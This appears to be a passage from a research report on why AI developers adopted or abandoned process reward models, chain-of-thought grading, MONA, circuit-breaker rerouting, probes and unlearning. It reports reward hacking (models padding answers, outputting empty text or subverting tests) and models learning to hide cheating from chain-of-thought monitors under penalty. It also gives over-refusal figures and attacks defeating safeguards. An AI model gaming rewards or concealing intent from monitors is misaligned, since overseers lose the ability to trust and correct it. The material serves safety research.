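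Using only the last step's score removes the reward for padding but makes the result depend heavily on the ending. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this on Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, an open PRM whose last score estimates the chance of success. They searched for 100-token strings that would raise the score of flawed solutions when added at the end. The strings they found were mostly connecting words, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and bits of formatting. On eight solutions not used in the search, one string raised the smaller PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The average score from the 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, so size offers some protection.

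Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model on AIME problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To find out what the model had learned, they reworded its answers to other problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The model had averaged 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain was due to style.

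If an answer's reward is its lowest step score, a model can't raise the reward with padding or a good ending, since neither improves the weakest step. But an answer with no content has no weak steps, so it can still score highly. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model this way using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

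An outcome reward might also have left accuracy near zero in these experiments. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek reported that even models of 7 and 16 billion made no meaningful progress on AIME with its own method. *Reward Under Attack* describes no run with an outcome reward for comparison. The more informative result is that the PRM scores rose almost to the maximum while the answers stayed wrong. The test was also harsh, because the model got no reward for correct answers, which a sensible developer would include.

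Adding a process reward model doesn't always help. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that edits video with software tools and is trained on an outcome reward for the finished result plus a fixed share of process reward for good steps. The judge that scored the steps gave high scores for inspecting the footage, reasoning and reflecting. The agent learned to do so much of this that 44.1% of its attempts were cut off before it had finished, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. After about 30 rounds of updates, its process reward was still rising while its outcome reward fell, and it ended up worse than an agent trained without the process reward on all but one type of task.

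### Replies from supporters of step rewards

These failures all come from fairly simple ways of using step scores, and several groups have proposed better ones. In the video experiment, the fix was to reduce the weight on the process reward to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. The agent got guidance early on, when it rarely finished a task well enough to learn from the outcome, and later had no incentive to overdo the behavior that the process reward encouraged. This reduced the hacking, and the agent reflected more often than it did under the fixed weight. The fix is also a partial concession to DeepSeek, since only the outcome reward remains by the end of training.

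*VeriGate* (2026) calls naive reliance on PRMs as the main reward "problematic" and uses a verifier to control step-level rewards. In an arrangement of this kind, step scores could count only when the final answer is right, so the model that only promised to solve the problem would earn nothing from them. The PRM would then choose among correct solutions, where hacking it does less damage. But the developer would still have to run the PRM on every solution and decide what a step is.

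*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes the problem to the PRM being a learned judge. Outcome rewards became reliable when developers checked answers by program instead of having a model judge them, but a PRM reintroduces a model's judgment at each step. The paper proposes checking the steps by program too. The model composes a program from building blocks with declared input and output types, and software tests each step against those declarations, so no one has to label anything. This requires steps in a formal language, and most chains of thought are ordinary prose.

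The case against PRMs is strong when a learned judge supplies much of the reward over a long training run, but fairly weak when the judge plays a small part alongside a check of the final answer. No developer has shown publicly whether that smaller role is worth its cost at frontier scale. Developers have since gone back to grading the reasoning in mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check.

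There is also the matter of the bad arguments that an outcome reward lets through. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to hard science questions by shortcuts, and conjectures that training on final answers encourages them, since guessing and then verifying the guess always earns at least as much as giving up. It doesn't claim to have shown this, and suggests a controlled training experiment. The conjecture does fit what Uesato and colleagues saw in 2022, when the model that had trained on final answers gave flawed reasoning for about a fifth of its right ones. DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs don't mention the soundness of the reasoning at all. On OpenAI's original argument, that was half of what PRMs were for. (Some safety researchers have since come to oppose rewarding a model's reasoning, on grounds that have nothing to do with cost.)

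DeepSeek was willing to give up some performance for better reasoning when it could easily measure the improvement. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so for R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the model slightly worse at its tasks, a small alignment tax, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the result more readable. A program can compute this reward by counting words, but it can't judge whether an argument is sound that way.

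Nobody outside the companies knows whether PRMs failed in closed models. OpenAI made the prediction about adoption and Google DeepMind published two of the main papers, but neither has said publicly whether a PRM helped to train its reasoning models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions grading answers, which could involve PRMs, answer checkers or something else. A company whose PRM worked well in training would have a commercial reason to keep quiet, while DeepSeek lost little by describing one that didn't, so failures are probably overrepresented in the public record.

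## The view that safety researchers changed their minds: rewarding a model's reasoning

DeepSeek dropped process reward models for practical reasons, but by then the safety argument for them had weakened too. In 2022 and 2023, safety researchers at several companies argued that developers should reward a model for reasoning well. By 2025, OpenAI was advising developers not to put any strong training pressure on a chain of thought, because people need to be able to trust it as evidence. On this view, the field learned that rewarding a model's reasoning was a bad safety technique, not a good one that companies neglected.

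The view that safety researchers changed their minds is a fair account of one practice, punishing a model for writing down bad thoughts. It fits less well with checking the steps of a mathematical solution, and it barely applies to judging an agent's actions one at a time, which some researchers say was the original idea.

### The original argument

Anthropic gave the broadest version in its 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety. A system trained on outcomes learns by trial and error, using whatever easy strategy gets the result. A system trained on its process is more like a pupil with an expert coach, who corrects the pupil's method and may not care whether the pupil wins during practice. Anthropic expected that people would still understand the individual steps, because training would encourage a step only if someone found it justified. The system would get no reward for succeeding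 by inscrutable means. Supervisors would mark down any step in which it deceived people or gathered resources to reach its goal, even if the outcome was good. The company thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability.

Uesato and colleagues had made a more precise argument about tampering, meaning that a system corrupts the feedback it learns from. An assistant that talks to the same users every day and earns reward for their total satisfaction can raise that total by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, as it happens, the assistant may still change their tastes, but the higher ratings that follow don't count towards the action that caused the change, so training doesn't reward the assistant for changing them. The alternative is to keep rewarding outcomes and penalise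 tampering, but Uesato and colleagues warned that this works only for tampering people can detect.

The researchers acknowledged that judging each step takes more human expertise than measuring the result. For example, a program can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption and chip area, but judging each placement takes a person who knows how to design chips.

Lightman and colleagues added that process supervision was "inherently safer" because it rewards a good chain of thought directly, instead of treating a good outcome as a sign of good reasoning. In the worst case, they wrote, a model trained on an imperfect measure of outcomes could learn to exploit that measure and become misaligned.

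Almost none of this had been tested. The experiments had shown that step labels reduce faulty reasoning in mathematics, and Uesato and colleagues thought the choice between rewarding steps and rewarding answers should matter least there. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers already discourages bad steps. But when a model is rewarded for satisfying a user, manipulating the user may help it earn the reward.

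### The argument for leaving the reasoning alone

Once developers had models that wrote long chains of thought, they found them useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes training a model on programming tasks. The model was of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models. It received a partly finished code repository and had to make all the tests pass. Sometimes it subverted the tests instead, and it often wrote this plainly in its reasoning. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, monitored it well when given that reasoning, and far better than a monitor that saw only the actions. During training, the model found two exploits that worked in nearly all of its training environments, and staff noticed and fixed the bugs behind each.

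OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to be so candid. Training doesn't penalise anything the model writes in its reasoning, and it favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the text tends to contain the thinking that produced the answer. Rewarding reasoning that looks good threatens both conditions.

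Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes the tests 40% of the time and cheating always passes. If passing gets a reward of 1, honest attempts average 0.4 and cheating gets 1. The developer then subtracts 0.7 whenever a monitor finds talk of cheating in the model's reasoning. Open cheating now gets 0.3, which is less than honest attempts average, as the developer intended. But cheating that the monitor misses still gets 1. The penalty therefore helps only until the model happens to cheat undetected during training, which becomes more likely as training continues.

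OpenAI's 2025 experiment had a similar result. When the company penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and solved more tasks properly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cases. OpenAI recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind to frontier models. It said that light pressure can make a model both more capable and better aligned, but that developers would struggle to tell when the model had begun to hide its intent.

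The experiment tested the penalty under harsher conditions than are necessary in practice, because the monitor that supplied it could read only the reasoning. A monitor that could also read the code would have caught some of the cheating. That doesn't justify the penalty, because people mainly want to read the reasoning when the actions are too complicated to judge, as with 10,000 lines of new code.

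### Google's accidental test

Google later got similar evidence by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

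These figures measure different things, but they can be put on one scale. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were openly mentioned. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as their telltale features did, there were 126 by the end, of which 46 were silent and 80 were openly mentioned. On that assumption, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Someone tracking only the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse.

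The damage was also less complete than in OpenAI's experiment. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so a monitor could still have found many of them. The penalty may have been weaker or the run shorter, but the quoted passage doesn't include enough detail to tell. In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure probably caused the fall.

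The run was small and not part of any production model, so it is not evidence that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa use it to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run also shows that a developer can penalise reasoning unintentionally. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

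### Whether restraint is enough

Not rewarding a model's reasoning directly would achieve little if ordinary training on outcomes degraded the reasoning anyway. A length limit could lead a model to write down less of its reasoning, and a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards, even if nobody grades the reasoning itself.

OpenAI tested for this with 13 evaluations of monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict something of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model used a hint or cheated. Monitorability did not materially fall across two of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs, and it rose in the early steps. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline at much larger scales. Monitorability also varied between tests, and was very low on one about sycophancy (telling users what they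 want to hear).

The policy has drawbacks. An unrestricted chain of thought may contain things a company can't show to users, so the company needs a second model to summarise or clean up the text. A developer who avoids light pressure on the chain of thought also gives up some performance. OpenAI describes another drawback, which it calls a monitorability tax. A small model that reasons at length can nearly match a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation per question. OpenAI says it may become necessary to accept this extra computation. So far the basic policy has been easy to follow, because grading only the outcome is also the simplest way to train.

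The policy may become less useful over time. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth to reason partly outside the usual sequence of steps. If the important reasoning moves out of the text, keeping the text honest will help less. Step-by-step grading would have the same problem, since it evaluates the same text.

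### Who changed their minds

Researchers disagree about how much of a reversal this was. In a 2025 online discussion, one alignment researcher recalled that a couple of years earlier the safety community had agreed that process-based training was preferable to outcome-based training, and cited the Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI documents. A Google DeepMind researcher recalled that perhaps 5 to 10 people there, out of thousands of employees, had been keen on process-based training for safety reasons. The same researcher said many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid it, also for safety reasons, because they did not want to put pressure on the chain of thought. Another participant agreed that some safety researchers had tried to resist outcome-based training, but said that most had not and that this position never had as much support as monitorability has now.

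The documents and the memories conflict less than they seem to. People who are enthusiastic about a method write papers on it, while colleagues who think it unwise usually just don't use it, so three documents written by a few dozen people can look like a consensus. One of those people, Bowen Baker, co-wrote both Lightman and colleagues' 2023 paper and OpenAI's 2025 warning. He may have changed his mind, but the two works also deal with different things. The paper was about scoring whether a step of algebra was right, and the warning was about penalizing a model for admitting to a plan to cheat.

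### Judging actions and grading thoughts

Some supporters of process-based training reply that the newer argument misses their point. They wanted people to judge a system's actions by their expected results, instead of rewarding whatever turned out to work. Uesato and colleagues noted that their distinction between process and outcome applies to actions of any kind, and that they focused on reasoning steps only because a model solving word problems takes no other actions. They also cautioned that the written reasoning may not match the reasoning inside the network. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving is closer to the patching they had warned against.

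MONA, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, is the clearest test of the original idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $t$ with the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of it:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$$

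Here $A(s_t,a_t)$ is the overseer's approval of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The approval can be non-myopic, since the overseer may think as far ahead as they like, but the training is myopic because later events don't change the credit for this step.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code, then wrote the code, and earned reward if the code passed. Suppose code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests according to whether the code later passes, which averages 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer scores the tests themselves and might give thorough ones 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, while whether the code passes affects only the training of the coding step. In the experiment, the model trained the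 ordinary way learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and the model trained with MONA did not.

MONA doesn't require reading a chain of thought, so the monitorability objection doesn't apply to it. It deliberately creates the myopia that chatbots acquired by accident because their training episodes lasted only one reply. It would also have prevented the padding exploit described earlier.

MONA has the same limits that Uesato and colleagues saw in the chip example. An agent can't learn a plan that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, so MONA will probably perform worse than ordinary training wherever such plans exist. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. No developer has publicly said that it uses MONA to train a frontier model. The DeepMind researcher in the 2025 discussion still favours process-based training but doesn't object to outcome rewards on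 short tasks with checkable answers. The researcher cares much more about long tasks where success is hard to define.

### When a reward on reasoning does harm

Experiments before 2026 gave mixed results on whether rewarding a model's reasoning makes it less informative. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation. They split the reward into one part that depends only on the output and another that depends only on the reasoning text, then asked whether the same reasoning text could earn both rewards while accurately describing the model's thinking.

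| Relation of the two rewards | Example | Expected effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Tests that can be gamed, plus a penalty for mentioning it | Harm |
| Orthogonal | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
| Aligned | A reward for sound steps, which also lead to better answers | None, or some benefit |

They trained models on two tasks, inserting a backdoor into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also noticeably harder to train on, which may be why some earlier experiments found no harm. In the coin task, a penalty on length was enough to cause a conflict, so a reward can reduce monitorability even if it doesn't target misbehaviour. DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language would presumably count as orthogonal.

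The researchers put process supervision in the aligned group. If they are right, the safety case against a mathematical PRM is weak, and results about punishing bad thoughts don't apply to it. But whether the rewards are aligned depends on the task as well as the PRM. When a model can solve a problem more easily by a lucky shortcut than by a sound argument, the answer check rewards the shortcut while the PRM rewards text that resembles an argument. Training could then produce tidy derivations that have little to do with how the model got its answer. A developer who knew which problems had shortcuts could remove them, and would then have less need for the PRM.

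This is awkward for supporters of PRMs, because the version that looked most promising on performance combined a small weight on step scores with a check of the final answer. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought the two kinds of training were interesting separately but that mixing them would be bad. The worry is plausible, but no published experiment has tested it on a frontier model with a PRM.

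Developers corrected a mistake by not adopting penalties on bad thoughts. Two companies saw the harm in their own training runs, and a third group of experiments explains when to expect it. The decision not to adopt PRMs was at least partly lucky. DeepSeek published its reasons in January 2025, two months before OpenAI's warning, and they concerned reward hacking and the resources PRMs require, not monitoring. At OpenAI, if the recollections are accurate, safety may have been a reason from the start. Only the failure to adopt MONA, which judges actions by foresight, looks like a real omission. Developers now train agents on very long tasks, and the evidence against grading a model's thoughts gives them no reason to leave MONA untried.

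## The view that substitutes overtook them: representation rerouting

A company may pass over an effective safety technique because another does the same job with less trouble. The company has to add each safeguard to a product that people already use, update it when new threats appear, and switch it off for customers who have good reason to ask dangerous questions. It may choose a somewhat weaker method if that method makes these tasks easy.

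Representation rerouting, which alters the internal states behind harmful answers, fits this explanation best of the five techniques. In 2024, it greatly reduced harmful answers from two small models after only 20 minutes of training for each. Leading developers have since described other defences against the same misuse. Some are classifiers, separate models that judge whether a conversation is harmful. Others are probes, tiny classifiers that read the main model's internal states. There is no public evidence that any frontier developer uses rerouting.

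### How rerouting works

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, the model's internal state at that layer. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Similar content tends to produce arrows that point in similar directions.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argued that ordinary refusal training leaves in place the internal states that produce harmful answers. The model learns to begin with a refusal, but an attacker who gets past that can still reach those states. Rerouting changes the states themselves. Because the same states should arise whichever attack is used, the developer needs examples of harmful answers but not of attacks.

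The developer keeps one copy of the model frozen as a record of the original states and adds adapters to a second copy. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that training can change while the original weights stay fixed. The developer also needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. Zou and colleagues had a model without safeguards write the harmful requests and answers, and they filled the ordinary set with everyday conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For a model that already refused well, they added examples of refusals to the ordinary set so that training would preserve the model's refusals.

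At each step, both copies read some text from each set, and the training algorithm compares their states. Let $h$ be a state in the frozen copy and $h'$ the matching state in the copy with adapters. On harmful text the loss is

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative values count as 0, so moving the new state past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two states, $L_{\text{keep}} = \|h - h'\|$.

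Suppose states had only two dimensions and the original state was (3, 4).

| New state | Loss if the text is harmful | Loss if the text is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | 0 | 10 |

The goal of training is therefore to turn a harmful (3, 4) into something like (4, −3) and leave an ordinary (3, 4) alone. With thousands of dimensions, there are thousands of perpendicular directions, and the loss is the same for all of them. When its states have moved this way, a model usually refuses or produces incoherent text. An earlier method for unlearning hazardous knowledge uses a similar loss but pushes the states towards one random direction.

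The balance between the two losses shifts during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{keep}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. All the weight is on the harmful text at the start, three-quarters of it halfway through, and half at the end. Training thus begins by disrupting the harmful states and gradually puts more effort into protecting the rest. Zou and colleagues ran 150 steps on a single GPU, with the losses applying at two of the model's layers.

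### Results and refused requests

They tested the method on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. The average in the table covers ten settings, one with plain harmful requests and nine with different kinds of attack.

| | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests obeyed, no attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
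| Harmful requests obeyed, average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

For comparison, a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained to withstand one particular attack still obeyed 31.7% of harmful requests on average and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Zou and colleagues also tested rerouting on Llama-3-8B when it was using software tools. The model complied with 58% of requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, before rerouting and 8% afterwards.

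The main drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests. On 500 real user requests, Zou and colleagues found that refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger increases in an independent test. It used four benchmarks of harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body. Averaged over the four, refusals rose from 9% to 35% for Llama-3-8B, from 12% to 46% for Mistral-7B and from 8% to 31% for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

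These figures probably overstate how often a typical user would be refused, because typical users seldom ask such questions. Lu and colleagues had also retrained the models with examples from attacks that unfold over several messages, so the models they tested were not the ones Zou and colleagues released. Ordinary refusal training did about as badly in the same test, averaging 37% for Llama. Lu and colleagues reduced the figure for rerouting to 15%, with nearly the same protection, by adding a third loss that separates harmful states from those for borderline but harmless requests. A company with plenty of data on borderline requests could presumably have made similar changes, so over-refusal alone doesn't explain why no company is known to have adopted the method.

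Rerouting also competed with other training methods. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about whether a request was harmful before answering. It balanced resisting attacks with answering harmless questions better than rerouted models with 8 billion parameters did. They measured unnecessary refusals with the XSTest benchmark, which Zou and colleagues had included in their ordinary training text, so the comparison, if anything, favoured rerouting.

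Later tests, including one by Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, showed that an attacker could defeat the defence.

### Cygnet and a line in a draft

Cygnet is the only named model known to use rerouting. Gray Swan, where much of the work on rerouting took place, built it from Llama-3-8B by combining rerouting with other ways of controlling internal states. Cygnet obeyed 0.8% of harmful requests on average across the same ten settings and scored slightly higher than the original model on general benchmarks. These results can't be attributed to rerouting alone, and a model of that size was far from the frontier.

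Of the frontier developers, xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closest to announcing that it would use the method. In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) cited the 2024 paper and listed circuit breakers among the safeguards that the company "may potentially utilize". The list in the August version, *Risk Management Framework* (2025), consisted of safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and filters on inputs and outputs, all of which xAI said it continued to "design and deploy". It no longer included circuit breakers, which were still absent from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) in June 2026.

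xAI did not explain the change. It may have tried rerouting and found it wanting, or never got round to trying it. Without evidence that it tried, the episode doesn't make rerouting a reversed technique. It does show that a frontier developer knew about the method, considered it, and ended up with a list that included filters.

### Classifiers and probes

Zou and colleagues had dismissed filters in 2024 as cumbersome and resource-intensive, which was a fair criticism of the systems of the time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The extra computation and the refusals limited how widely the company could use that version.

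Anthropic's newer system avoids most of the extra computation by starting with a probe. As the model writes, the probe multiplies each number in the model's internal states by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model already computes those states to write its answer, so the probe adds very little work. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

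If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues used this system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long shadow deployment, which scored real traffic without affecting what users saw, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Running the system took 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation of classifiers. In about 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

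Google has also deployed probes against cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed that deployment. The probes studied read only the user's input. The chosen design made slightly more errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash gave fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone.

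Probes took a lot of work to get this far. One standard design missed 88% of attacks the researchers had placed inside very long prompts, while the design they chose missed 3%. In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, still listed three problems that kept probes from wide adoption: accuracy, locating the harm within a conversation, and the overhead of running them on every token. Their own probe, built at Reflection AI for its Beam model, caught 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for a large language model reading the text. It slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra GPU. Some of the conversations they started from came from Gray Swan, which also helped invent rerouting.

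Other developers rely on classifiers that read text. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on a sensitive subject such as biology, and a more computationally intensive classifier examines the conversations that do. Bengio and colleagues say content filters are very effective at reducing misuse but need extra computation and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

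### Why a weaker method could win

In the only direct comparison with a substitute, which Zou and colleagues ran themselves, rerouting stopped more harmful requests than probes did. They trained the probes on the same harmful and ordinary texts they had used for rerouting, and set the detection threshold so that both methods refused about as many harmless requests. Averaged over five settings, Llama complied with 6.8% of harmful requests with the better of two probes and 3.1% with rerouting. For Mistral, the figures were 14.3% and 11.2%. The test favoured the probes, because the attackers did not know about them. However, these were early probes that read a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues later found that reading every layer worked much better, but they compared their probes with other classifiers and not with a rerouted model.

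Attackers defeat probes as well as rerouting, so the successful attacks on rerouting do not settle the matter either. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

The practical differences are larger. A false alarm from a probe needn't reach the user. Of every 10,000 exchanges in Anthropic's test, the probe escalated about 550 to a second stage, and the system would have refused about 5. Most of the probe's mistakes used only a little extra computation. Rerouting has no second stage, so if the states for a harmless request lie too close to the harmful ones, the user gets a refusal or a spoiled answer. In the test on real requests, rerouting raised Llama's refusal rate by 4 percentage points, or 400 in every 10,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's system covered only a few kinds of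 weapon and rerouting covered harm in general. But Anthropic had found even 38 refusals in 10,000 a hindrance.

Classifiers are also easier to test and adjust. A developer can run one silently on real traffic for a month, as Anthropic did, then change the threshold if it raises too many alarms. To learn as much about a rerouted model, the developer would have to run a second copy of the whole model and compare the answers. Correcting it would mean more training and another round of tests on everything else the model does. Most of that work would be in the testing, since the training is quick on a small model. A classifier that reads text can stay in place when the model behind it changes, but a developer has to train a new probe for each model because a probe fits the internal states of only one.

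Being able to switch a safeguard off matters because some people need the dangerous answers. xAI's August 2025 framework allows the company to exempt vetted users, such as safety auditors and large customers under contract. The company can skip a filter for those accounts. It could also exempt them from rerouting by detaching the adapters, but it would then have to maintain and serve two versions of the model.

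These reasons explain why a company would choose classifiers first, but not why it would leave out rerouting altogether. Zou and colleagues suggested using both, and rerouting doesn't make a model more expensive to run. Perhaps developers judged that the extra protection would not justify the extra refusals, but none has published a test of the combination at frontier scale. The case for substitutes is weakest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out the developer's filters. Rerouting is built into the weights, although further training may remove it.

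### Whether probes are a partial adoption

Zou and colleagues defined circuit breaking broadly, as a family of techniques that "monitor or remap" the states behind harmful output. By that definition, Anthropic and Google use it. Kramár and colleagues also cite the circuit breakers paper for some of the simple probes they set out to improve.

However, probes are much older than rerouting. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues place rerouting in a separate group of methods that retrain the model. The two also treat the same state differently. Suppose a probe scores each state $(x, y)$ in the earlier example as $0.6x + 0.8y$. The harmful state (3, 4) scores 5, which sets off an alarm, but the state doesn't change, and the model will write the harmful answer unless another part of the system stops it. Rerouting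 moves the state to (4, −3), which scores 0. A developer who rerouted a model would have to retrain its probes, because the old ones could miss the content they were meant to catch.

The original safety argument for rerouting doesn't apply to probes either. Zou and colleagues wanted to remove the model's ability to produce harmful output, so that it would be safer wherever it ran. A model with a probe keeps that ability, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the safeguard. Probes have the same aim as rerouting and use the same internal states, but they don't use its losses or change the model. Rerouting has stalled, and it counts as partly adopted only under a definition broad enough to include a method from 2016.

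## Hazardous-knowledge unlearning and the methods preferred to it

Refusal training, classifiers and probes leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep users from reaching it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. If a model doesn't know how to make a virus more transmissible, an attacker who gets past its refusals gains very little. Like rerouting, unlearning changes the model's weights, so it could also protect open-weight models.

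No frontier developer has publicly said that it unlearns hazardous knowledge in this way. Several say they filter hazardous text out of their pretraining data. In published tests, filtering withstands attempts to restore the knowledge far better than unlearning does. But a filter is hard to revise after training, and developers disclose so little about theirs that outsiders can't tell how much knowledge the filters keep out.

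### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common test for this kind of unlearning. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so experts wrote multiple-choice questions about closely related knowledge. Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous, for example, is a precursor to developing new ones. The first version had 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the version published in conference proceedings has 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

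Li and colleagues checked the proxy by testing two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. A low score on the public questions is therefore fairly good evidence that a model also lacks the more dangerous knowledge. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because building a weapon takes much more than answering questions about one.

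Their unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), resembles representation rerouting, which came a few months later. Again, $h$ is an internal state in a frozen copy of the model and $h'$ is the matching state in the copy being trained. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \|h' - c\,u\|^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h' - h\|^2$$

where $u$ is a direction picked at random before training and then held fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it the state should go. Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, with the first loss applied to hazardous text and the second to ordinary text.

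Suppose a state has two dimensions and starts at (3, 4), which has length 5. If $u$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $c$ is 20, the target for hazardous text is (16, 12), which has length 20. The loss is $13^2 + 8^2 = 233$ if the state stays where it was and zero if it reaches the target. All hazardous text has the same target, whatever its subject, so the states should carry less and less information about the subject. Li and colleagues also found that later layers have trouble processing states this long.

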